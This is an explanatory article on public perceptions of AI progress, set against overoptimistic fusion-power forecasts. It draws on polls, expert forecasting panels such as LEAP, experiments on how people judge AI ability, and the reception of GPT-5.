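# Public perceptions of AI progress and the record of overoptimistic technology forecasts

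## What is meant by progress, a timeline and hype?

Public perceptions of AI progress are the beliefs that people without technical training hold about how fast AI is improving and how soon it will matter to them. People form these beliefs partly from the AI systems they see in use and partly from their memories of other technologies that scientists and companies promised but did not deliver on time.

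In June 2022, AI image generators could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but if the user asked for the lipstick on the fox, they tended to put it on the astronaut. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued about how long this would last. One commenter, Vitor, thought that truly solving it looked "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with the whole of human intelligence. Others expected it to take an entirely new kind of AI. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that three years later an OpenAI model got all five test scenes right.

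Fusion power has taken longer than predicted. *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*, a book review, quotes the physicist Homi Bhabha, who told a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955 that someone would find a method for controlled fusion "within the next two decades". No fusion plant has yet supplied power to a grid. The industry has raised $14.2 billion since 2021, but *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) still called the technology unproven at commercial scale.

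A forecast of rapid AI progress will seem credible to someone thinking of image generators, but probably not to someone thinking of fusion power. Before asking who is right, it helps to establish what such forecasts are about, because people use "progress" to mean quite different things and many forecasts are too vague to be right or wrong.

### How the two technologies work

A fusion reactor is meant to heat light atomic nuclei until they join, and to turn the energy they release into electricity. The usual fuel is a mix of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. These fuse only above 100 million degrees Celsius, according to *How fusion energy works*, a guide from the UK's fusion research body, UKAEA, whereas the centre of the Sun is at about 15 million. Fuel that hot is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles, and contact with a solid wall would cool and contaminate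 it. Many laboratories therefore use magnets to hold it away from the walls of a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. *Fusion Energy*, from ITER, an international project that is building a large tokamak in France, explains that the plasma has to be hot enough for nuclei to collide violently, dense enough for them to collide often, and held together for long enough. Each reaction makes a helium nucleus, which the magnets trap and which helps to keep the plasma hot, and a neutron, which has no charge and escapes with about 80 percent of the energy. In a power station, the neutrons would heat the surrounding walls, and that heat would make steam to drive turbines. Physicists measure performance by the fusion gain, often written as Q, which is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that goes into the fuel. At a gain of one, the two amounts are equal. A power station needs a much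 higher gain because it also has to run its lasers or magnets and loses energy when it turns heat into electricity.

DALL-E 2, the OpenAI model at issue in 2022, made pictures by a method called diffusion. Engineers take a large collection of captioned pictures and add random noise to each one, a little at a time, until only noise is left. They then train a neural network to reverse the process, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes. The network receives a noisy picture, its caption and a number for how far the process has gone, and estimates the added noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the real noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step, using the user's prompt at every step. The same prompt therefore gives a different picture when the starting noise is different (*The Probabilistic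 Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the mathematics). The model that passed Alexander's test in 2025 works at least partly in another way. OpenAI (2025) describes it as autoregressive, which means that it builds its output piece by piece and predicts each piece from the ones before, much as a chatbot does with words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) does not explain how the company's newest image model makes a picture.

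### Four things that people call progress

"Progress" sometimes means a laboratory result, in which a team makes something happen at least once under conditions it controls. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which heats and squeezes its fuel with lasers and uses no magnets, reached a fusion gain of 1.5 in December 2022. No controlled experiment had exceeded a gain of 1 before, as Wurzel and Hsu record in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). In April 2025 the lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules to a target that released 8.6 megajoules, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility.

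Benchmark scores are another kind of evidence. In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score systems. It summarizes a lot of work in one number that people can follow over the years. Fusion has a similar measure in the triple product, which is the plasma's density times its temperature times its confinement time. But a higher number does not always bring more of what people want. Wurzel and Hsu warn that the same triple product can correspond to different values of the gain. The American tokamak TFTR has held the triple-product record for tokamaks since 1996, but the European machine JET reached the highest gain of any tokamak a year later without breaking that record.

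The same thing happened with image generation. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind DALL-E 2, reported a new best score on a standard statistical comparison of generated and real images, among models that had not trained on the test's own photographs. Yet the model struggled to draw "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Ramesh and colleagues suspected that its compressed code for an image did not tie each colour to its object. The score did not reveal this weakness, which Vitor and Alexander would soon bet on.

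Most people don't follow laboratories or benchmarks, and first encounter a technology when it becomes a product they can use. This section therefore distinguishes capability, what a system can do when tested, from deployment, its use in ordinary life and work. The gap between them can be very short. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced the company's new image generator on March 25, 2025, and the company began releasing it to ChatGPT users, including free users, the same day. In fusion, the gap is likely to be long even if all goes well. Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. But he expects early plants to need about ten years of testing and puts a commercial reactor nearer the middle of the century, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups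 keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

A technology can also affect the economy by raising output, lowering prices, and creating or eliminating jobs. These effects usually come later still and are hard to attribute to a single cause. Many people can use a product before economists detect its effects in national statistics. Investment reflects what investors expect from a technology, though it is easily mistaken for an economic effect. Investors have put billions into fusion, for example, but their expectations can be wrong.

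A forecast can be right about one kind of progress and wrong about another. Suppose someone in 2010 had predicted that fusion would "work" by 2025. The prediction was right if "work" meant succeeding in the laboratory, but wrong if it meant serving as a source of power. NIF's shot of December 2022 released 3.15 megajoules, about one and a half times the energy the lasers delivered to the target. But the lasers consumed about 422 megajoules of electricity for that shot, by TechSpot's figures. The fusion energy was less than one percent of that, and it came as heat and radiation, with no turbine to turn it into electricity.

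### How to score a forecast

A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will reach a stated milestone. To score one, a judge needs an unambiguous milestone, a date or a probability, and an outcome.

The milestone causes the most trouble. Helion, an American fusion company, used to predict that its prototype Polaris would demonstrate "net electricity", more electricity than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. In 2026 it changed the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which only requires Polaris to turn some fusion energy into electricity, as Neuhauser reports in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026). Helion's explanation is that the industry had never defined "net electricity" well. That is a little hard to accept, since fusion developers commonly use the term and nearly all of them are working towards that goal. Helion's website also says its first power plant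 will "begin initial operations" in 2028, without defining the phrase. If by January 2029 the plant is connected to the grid but has supplied no electricity, Helion and its critics could honestly disagree about whether the forecast was correct. Bhabha's 1955 forecast has some of the same looseness, because it predicted a method for releasing fusion energy rather than a power station.

Forecast dates can also be hard to check. Many forecasters give a years-away figure, the number of years from the forecast to the milestone. If physicists say in every decade that fusion is thirty years away, the date they imply moves ten years later each decade. The fusion physicist Paz-Soldan describes this habit in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*. Paz-Soldan now speaks of a "decadal timescale" and adds that this is no promise of exactly ten years. The caution is honest, but it leaves very little to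 check ten years from now.

A forecast is too early if the milestone has not been reached by the predicted date, as with Helion's forecast of 2024, and too late if the milestone is reached before then. Vitor, who bet that image generators would not manage the test scenes by June 2025, expected slower progress than occurred.

Nobody can score a forecast until the milestone is reached or its date passes. Helion's contract with Microsoft requires the new plant to be on the grid and operating by the end of 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects its tokamak SPARC to pass a gain of one some time after it starts up. In August 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) put the start-up "in coming months". Sceptics may have good reasons to expect failure, but that expectation is also a forecast, and nobody can score it yet. The plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas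 told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", while admitting to being on the pessimistic side about every fusion company.

Until a technology arrives, the only forecast dates we can check are those that have passed, and every one of them was too early. This makes the record lopsided, because it leaves out people who said fusion would arrive in 2060. The failure of all the old fusion dates therefore partly reflects which dates have passed. To show that fusion forecasters as a group leaned towards optimism, we would also have to know how many of them, at the time, gave dates that are still in the future.

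Some forecasters give a probability, which is more informative but takes more work to score. A common summary is the median forecast, which is either the date by which a forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened, or the middle forecast of a group. A standard way to score probabilities is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Astral Codex Ten reports that users of prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave a 62 percent chance that a judge would find an AI had passed Alexander's image test by the end of 2023. The judge found no such AI, so their score was 0.62², or about 0.38. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent would have got a better score, 0.25. But events that a good forecaster puts at 62 percent should fail to happen 38 percent of the time, so it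 takes a long run of forecasts to tell skill from luck.

Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond what the evidence available at the time supports, so whether a forecast came true doesn't settle whether it was hype. Outsiders often can't settle it either, because they can't see enough of the evidence. Helion promised net electricity years before almost any other developer did, which looks bad, but it also shares much less of its research than its competitors do, so people outside the company have little to check the promise against. Shankland has an obvious interest too, as an employee of the company building SPARC. That is a reason to look at the evidence, and in this case some decent evidence is available. The company has tested thirteen of the main magnets, and it designed the machine for a gain above ten, which leaves a margin if the plasma performs worse than the engineers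 hope.

### Who makes the forecasts

A lay observer is someone without technical training in a technology, and an expert is someone who studies or builds it for a living. The labels depend on the subject, so a plasma physicist is an expert on fusion but probably a lay observer of image generators. Understanding how a technology works is a different skill from predicting when it will arrive, and experts often depend for their funding on the technology they are forecasting. A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions such as wars and elections. Superforecasters may have no special knowledge of AI. They have shown that they can put sensible probabilities on events, but only their scores on questions about a fast-moving technology can show whether that skill carries over to it.

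A forecaster who takes the outside view predicts from the record of similar cases, called the reference class, rather than from the details of the case at hand. The forecast then depends almost entirely on which cases count as similar. AI progress looks slow if the reference class is fusion and fast if it is image generators.

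## What does the public say about the speed of AI?

Surveys about the speed of AI collect three kinds of answers from the public: value judgements about whether AI is moving too fast, reports of whether it is moving faster than people expected, and forecasts of what it will be able to do by a given year. Only the forecasts can later be judged right or wrong.

News reports often mix up polls about the speed of AI. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* gives two figures in its first bullet point: 71 percent of Americans think AI is evolving too quickly, and 51 percent think it is evolving faster than they expected. Two organizations collected these figures, seven weeks apart. TechRadar credits each figure to the right pollster further down, but Çelebi (2026), in *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*, attributes both to the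 polling company YouGov. The confusion may have arisen because YouGov's poll also contains a figure of 51 percent, for the share of Americans who feel pessimistic about AI's long-term effects.

### Is AI moving too fast?

In a YouGov (2026) poll of Americans for *The Economist* on May 9–11, 71 percent said AI development was moving too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. When YouGov asked a similar question on May 29–June 1, 65 percent said "too quickly", 22 percent said about right and 1 percent said too slow.

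The apparent drop in concern over three weeks may only reflect how the figures treat people who weren't sure. The May answers add up to 100 percent, so everyone in the figures chose one of the three speeds. The June answers add up to 88 percent, and the other 12 percent presumably weren't sure. Among the people who chose a speed in June, about 74 percent said AI was too fast, slightly more than in May.

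The Pew Research Center got much the same result from a larger sample. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pew's survey of 5,119 US adults on February 17–23. In that survey, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, 2 percent thought it was too slow and 16 percent weren't sure. Among those who had a view, 75 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. In all three polls, that share was between 71 and 75 percent.

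The agreement is reassuring because the pollsters recruit their respondents differently. YouGov uses an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys, and Pew uses its own standing panel. The June YouGov poll surveyed 1,604 adult US citizens, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026).

Wording seems to matter less than one might think. In January 2026, Fox News asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, which is closer to deployment than to capability. Six in ten said it was moving too quickly, three in ten said the pace was right and 6 percent said it was too slow (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). I suspect few respondents separate what AI can do from how widely people use it, so these polls probably measure a reaction to both.

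Majorities of every party and age group in the YouGov polls thought AI was advancing too fast. In May, 77 percent of Democrats, 69 percent of Independents and 68 percent of Republicans held this view, as did 64 percent of adults under 30 and 79 percent of those 65 and older. These gaps are small by American standards. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and also note that AI has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue. They found that people knew little about AI and that pessimism about its effect on jobs was widespread.

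Surveys give little reason to think that familiarity with AI makes people comfortable with its pace, though the ones cited here don't directly compare how users and non-users judge it. The age gap fits the idea that familiarity helps, since adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57 percent against 28 percent in Pew's survey). But in the same survey, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those 50 and older. Gallup (2026) also found that young adults' attitudes soured the most in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on a national poll, found that 50 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, against 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

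### Is AI moving faster than people expected?

Interviewers for the same Quinnipiac poll telephoned 1,397 randomly selected US adults on March 19–23, 2026, and asked whether AI development was moving "faster than you expected". Fifty-one percent said it was, 38 percent said it was moving about as fast as they had expected, and 8 percent said it was slower. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points.

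Age made little difference, except among the oldest people. In both the youngest group of adults, born from 1997 to 2008, and baby boomers, born from 1946 to 1964, 54 percent were surprised. Among people born before 1946, 42 percent were surprised and 14 percent gave no answer. Women (56 percent) were more often surprised than men (45 percent), and Democrats (58 percent) more often than Republicans (51 percent).

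People who said "faster" were in effect saying that they had expected slower progress, and they outnumbered those who had expected faster progress by about six to one. This is some evidence that the public has underestimated AI, but it is weak because nobody wrote the earlier forecasts down. Someone who had expected nothing from AI and someone who had expected a lot could both be surprised. People also tend to remember having expected whatever happened, which would increase the number who said "about as fast".

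It is also unclear whether they were surprised by improvements in AI products, by the products' spread, or by both. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent, and the share who had made images with it rose from 16 to 24 percent.

### What does the public expect AI to do, and when?

Fewer surveys ask ordinary people for dates, and some of those use milestones that would be very hard to check. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports on US surveys from 2021 to 2023, found that people expected sentient AI increasingly soon, but there is no agreed test for sentience. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports on a survey that asked 1,026 Swedes about several developments, including superintelligence and unemployment caused by AI. Older respondents tended to expect both sooner.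 The response rate was only 25 percent, and the researchers say it is unclear how informed the guesses were.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a more careful attempt. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started it in June 2025 and sends its members five or six questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves of questions. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Each question comes with background information and, where possible, a past value to start from. For many quantities, members give low, median and high forecasts, and they explain their reasons in writing. The institute rewards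 accuracy on questions it can score soon enough.

The public sample is unusual because it consists largely of people who had already worked hard on the institute's earlier projects, some of which lasted several weeks. The institute then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with no education beyond high school, because it had too few of both. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to match the US population in age, gender, race, income, education and party. But weighting can't correct for the members being more interested in forecasting than the average American. The median public member spent 29 minutes on each survey, while Pew aims for surveys that take ten to fifteen.

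LEAP's public members seem to like AI more than most Americans do. In the eighth wave, 42 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, while only 16 percent of Pew's respondents expected a positive effect on society over the same period. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) has a similar figure, 17 percent, for the next ten years. Part of the gap could come from the answer choices, since Pew and Annenberg both let people say that the effects would be equally good and bad. But even among Pew's respondents who chose either positive or negative, only about 29 percent chose positive. Nobody knows whether a more typical group would also give different dates.

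The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question used the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. LEAP asked when an AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The table gives each group's median or mean answer to this question and two others, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

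| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year in which AI reaches eight-hour tasks at 80% success (median) | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| AI's expected impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale: 2025 forecast, then 2026 forecast (mean) | 7.18, then 7.25 | 7.86, then 8.06 | 7.50, then 7.89 |

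The public's answers to the first two questions are hard to reconcile. Their median forecasts were that the best time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey to 3 hours by the end of the year, but wouldn't reach eight hours until 2037. The first forecast implies a doubling in a little over eight months. If the time horizon kept doubling at that rate, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2027. Even if it gained only another 1.5 hours every eight months, it would get there in the spring of 2029.

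It could be that many people expect AI to hit a wall soon. I think it is more likely that they answered the two questions separately, reading the near one off the figure they had been shown and the distant one off a general sense that such things take a long time. The two medians may also belong to different people. Experts and superforecasters show the same pattern in a milder form, since their own forecasts for 2026 would lead to eight hours some time in 2027. (The near forecasts were already looking low before the survey closed: on May 8, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.)

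The last row of the table uses a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. LEAP asked its members in mid-2025 and again nine months later how likely AI was to reach each level by 2040. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20, while the public's rose by only 0.07. The level that superforecasters most often thought likeliest rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026.

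The public also expected less than the experts on most questions in the first three waves. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, and the median member of the public thought 10 percent. (Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, misprints the experts' figure as 80 percent in its list of highlights.) For self-driving cars' share of ride-hailing trips in 2030, the experts' median was 20 percent and the public's was 12 percent. Across all the forecasts about AI progress, the public expected less than the experts in 71 percent of cases, more in 21 percent and about the same in 9 percent, by the Forecasting Research Institute's count. One exception was AI's electricity use by 2030, which the public expected to be higher than the experts did.

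Murphy and colleagues tested whether the public's forecasts differed from experts' because public members put in less effort. They compared public members who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress from AI. The medians make experts and the public look further apart than they are. A randomly chosen expert would give a faster forecast than a randomly chosen public member only somewhat more often than chance.

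The results of an early LEAP question are harder to interpret than those on eight-hour tasks. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. The institute first misreported the answers as the chances of each scenario, then revised the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected.

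### Why people can find AI too fast and still expect less of it

Most people think AI is moving too fast, but they also expect less progress than the experts do. These views are compatible, because AI can progress more slowly than experts expect and still move faster than people want or think society can cope with.

Many of the public's complaints about AI would still apply if it stopped improving. In Pew's survey, 71 percent expected greater use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. More than 10,000 participants in an experiment worried more about present problems, such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs, than about future catastrophes, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Someone who thinks the rules are already years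 behind has a good reason to say AI is moving "too fast", even with no view about what it will be able to do by 2030.

In the June YouGov poll, the same people answered questions about both AI's pace and its ability. Of them, 65 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 43 percent said it was currently worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, and only 17 percent said it was better. Since the first two figures add up to 108 percent, at least 8 percent of respondents must have held both views, and the true figure is probably much higher.

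People who expect AI to arrive sooner also tend to welcome it. In LEAP's eighth wave, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 42 percent of the public. If people found AI too fast mainly because they expected rapid progress, we would expect those who think it will arrive sooner to be less positive about it.

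In March and April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether products and services using AI would "profoundly change" people's daily lives within three to five years. Stanford HAI reports that 67 percent agreed, including more than 80 percent in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore. People in China and Indonesia were also the most excited about such products, and fewer than half of them were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

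Over time, though, the two have risen together. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of respondents worldwide who expected profound change rose from 60 to 67 percent, and the share who were nervous rose from 39 to 52 percent. Ipsos changed the set of countries it surveyed, so some of the rise may not reflect a change in opinion. The question about change also concerns effects on daily life, and people could expect large effects even if AI hardly improves.

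### Do shorter timelines make people worry more?

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 and published the results in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, teachers and nurses. The predicted year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also said whether they supported policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

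Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of any of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a timeline, they found more concern about unemployment than in the fourth group, but no difference in support for the policies.

*People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), from Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that when the texts were analyzed separately, only the 2060 text raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. The researchers suggest that readers may have found 2060 more believable than 2026, which was then less than three years away. The result is weak evidence that the public has learned to discount promises of imminent breakthroughs, because a significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the two groups differ.

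The texts also did little to change people's own estimates of when jobs would disappear. Reading a short text about expert predictions apparently didn't persuade most people that AI would take jobs soon, so we can't learn from the experiment how worried they would be if they believed it.

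## What do people go by when they judge how fast AI is improving?

In Menon and Zhang's experiment, expert predictions barely changed people's own estimates, so people probably base those estimates on what they come across in daily life. Judging how fast AI is improving requires comparing it at two or more points in time, but hardly anyone gives an AI system the same task every six months. People go instead by the AI they happen to use, a funny mistake a friend told them about, or a headline about a new model. Researchers have run good experiments on how people judge an AI system's ability from a few of its answers. There is much less evidence on how people judge its rate of improvement, and many claims about that are inferences from those experiments.

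### The AI that people use themselves

In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that people disagree about AI partly because they use different models. Many sceptics, he said, had last tried a free or outdated one, typically the free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year. Another group used the newest models for professional work in programming, mathematics and research, where he thought progress had been massive that year. In his view, the two groups were talking past each other (The Decoder, *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*).

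Karpathy's example was ChatGPT's voice mode, which could still "fumble the dumbest questions" in Instagram videos while the best programming agent OpenAI sold spent an hour restructuring code on its own. Willison (2026) points out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, although people might expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024. Someone who talked to ChatGPT in 2024 and again in the spring of 2026 could have correctly concluded that voice mode had changed little.

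Heavy users do think more highly of AI. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) reports a July poll that asked 1,110 US adult citizens to compare AI with humans on questions that need factual knowledge, complex reasoning or creativity. On all three, people who said they used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never used it to call it better than humans. This fits Karpathy's account, but people who already think AI is good also have more reason to use it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the best paid model to a random half of a group for a year and then compare the halves.

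### Tasks that earlier models could already do

Karpathy also argued, according to Pixelbrix's *Karpathy in 2026*, that even people who pay for the best model may see only modest gains in search, advice or writing. Companies improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of those two subjects, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with answers that are harder to check. So a person who uses AI for letters and recipes may be right that little has changed for them.

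Some gains are also too small to notice in daily life. If a chatbot goes from answering 98 percent of everyday questions correctly to 99.5 percent, it makes a quarter as many mistakes. But someone who asks it ten questions a week would go from about ten wrong answers a year to about three, and would have to catch and count the errors to see the change.

Opinions of AI's abilities have moved slowly in the business surveys that Gallup runs with Bentley University. In May 2023, they asked 5,458 US adults to compare AI with people on nine tasks. About two-thirds thought AI was worse than people at driving, at recommending medical advice and at recommending whom to hire, according to Bentley-Gallup's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (2023). When Gallup (2026) interviewed another 3,270 adults on May 4–11, 2026, the share who thought AI was worse had fallen by seven percentage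 points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, and had hardly changed for hiring. Roughly six in ten still thought AI was worse at driving. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) notes that the shift was mostly towards "about as well as people". The share who called AI better than people rose only for helping students with homework, from 26 to 29 percent.

Measured capability changed far more in the same three years. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that AI time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year recently. At those rates, the length of software tasks AI could complete grew more than a hundredfold between the two surveys.

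The contrast is a little unfair to the public, though. Time horizons mostly measure programming, so they are weak evidence of whether a car can drive itself or a chatbot can give sound medical advice. The survey also offered only three answers, so a system could improve a lot and still be "worse than people". The small changes show that few people have stopped rating AI as worse than people, but people could have noticed improvement without changing their answer.

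### Silly mistakes and fluent answers

Some AI failures are famous, such as chatbots that could not count the letters in a common word and image generators that drew hands with too many fingers. People remember them partly because the tasks are so easy for humans. An adult who can't count the letters in a word probably can't do advanced mathematics either, so failing at an easy task is good evidence of low ability in a person. It is much weaker evidence about AI, which can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier.

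People seem to judge AI much as they would judge a person. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports lab experiments in which people treated an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy, and its successes on tasks humans find hard, as highly informative about its overall performance. This distorted their beliefs in predictable ways and could lead them to make poor choices about when to use it. The paper also reports a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Unhelpful answers that didn't resemble what a person might have expected to hear damaged trust more than those that did, even though they were no less informative than the others.

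A later experiment makes the pattern less certain. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. Depending on the group, the tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. But bids averaged 23 cents after failures on the simplest diagrams and 25 after failures on the most complex, a difference that could well be due to chance.

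One possible reason is that participants saw a summary of the tool's error rate before they bid, so a single silly mistake had less effect on their overall impression. A viral video comes with no such summary. Both studies also measured opinions of a tool at only one point in time. A famous failure could plausibly keep shaping opinion long after engineers have fixed it, but neither experiment tested that.

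Judging AI like a person can also lead people to overestimate it. If a person explains college physics well, we reasonably assume they can do school arithmetic. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate how well the AI would do compared with themselves.

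Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences on a larger scale. Participants estimated how likely a chatbot was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, trained a model on them to predict when people would change their estimates, and used it to predict which questions people would give to various chatbots. When mistakes were serious, the largest chatbots could do worse than smaller ones, because people drew overconfident conclusions from short exchanges and trusted the large chatbots with questions those chatbots got wrong. This result comes from a simulation based on real judgements, and the chatbots are now old.

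*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found, in experiments with answers from two older models, that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A first conversation with a chatbot may therefore leave someone with too high an opinion of AI. If a later mistake disappoints them, they may conclude that AI has stopped improving when they had overrated it at the start, though this is a guess because the experiments did not follow people over time.

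### How a disappointing launch became a slowdown

People who don't use AI much hear about it when a company launches a new model, so they may judge how fast the field is moving by how well the launch goes. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 is the clearest case. Its predecessor, GPT-4, had come out in March 2023, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised expectations in the meantime. In January 2025 he wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, and he later compared using GPT-5 to talking to a "PhD-level expert".

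The launch of GPT-5 went badly. OpenAI presented misleading graphs of the model's performance, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports. The new ChatGPT chose automatically between a fast model and a more capable one, and TechTalks' *OpenAI's GPT-5* (2025) describes complaints that it picked the weaker one too often. Some users disliked the change so much that OpenAI made its older models available again. Altman admitted the company had "totally screwed up" the launch, according to IEEE Spectrum (2025).

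Many commentators read GPT-5's tepid reception as a sign that AI itself was slowing down. The Conversation published *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued?* (2025) four days after the release, and Calcalist's *AI plateau?* described researchers questioning whether much more progress was possible. In Advisor Perspectives' *Is AI Winter Upon Us?* (2025), a columnist who had predicted a shortage of tangible progress that year saw the reception as a reason to revisit the question. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* suggested that selling investors a vision known to be out of reach could amount to securities fraud.

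They had some evidence. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, GPT-5 scored 9.9 percent, while the rival model Grok 4 Thinking scored 16 percent. But OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini in April, and they had topped the leaderboards, so some of the progress since GPT-4 had already reached users under other names. A company decides when to release a model and what to call it, which makes the step from one numbered model to the next a poor measure of how fast the field is moving. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* said at the time that the model was no big step up from GPT-4, but that this didn't mean AI progress had stalled.

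Progress in mathematics and programming continued. By January 2026, METR had given Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes at a 50 percent success rate (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026 (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Also in September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics.

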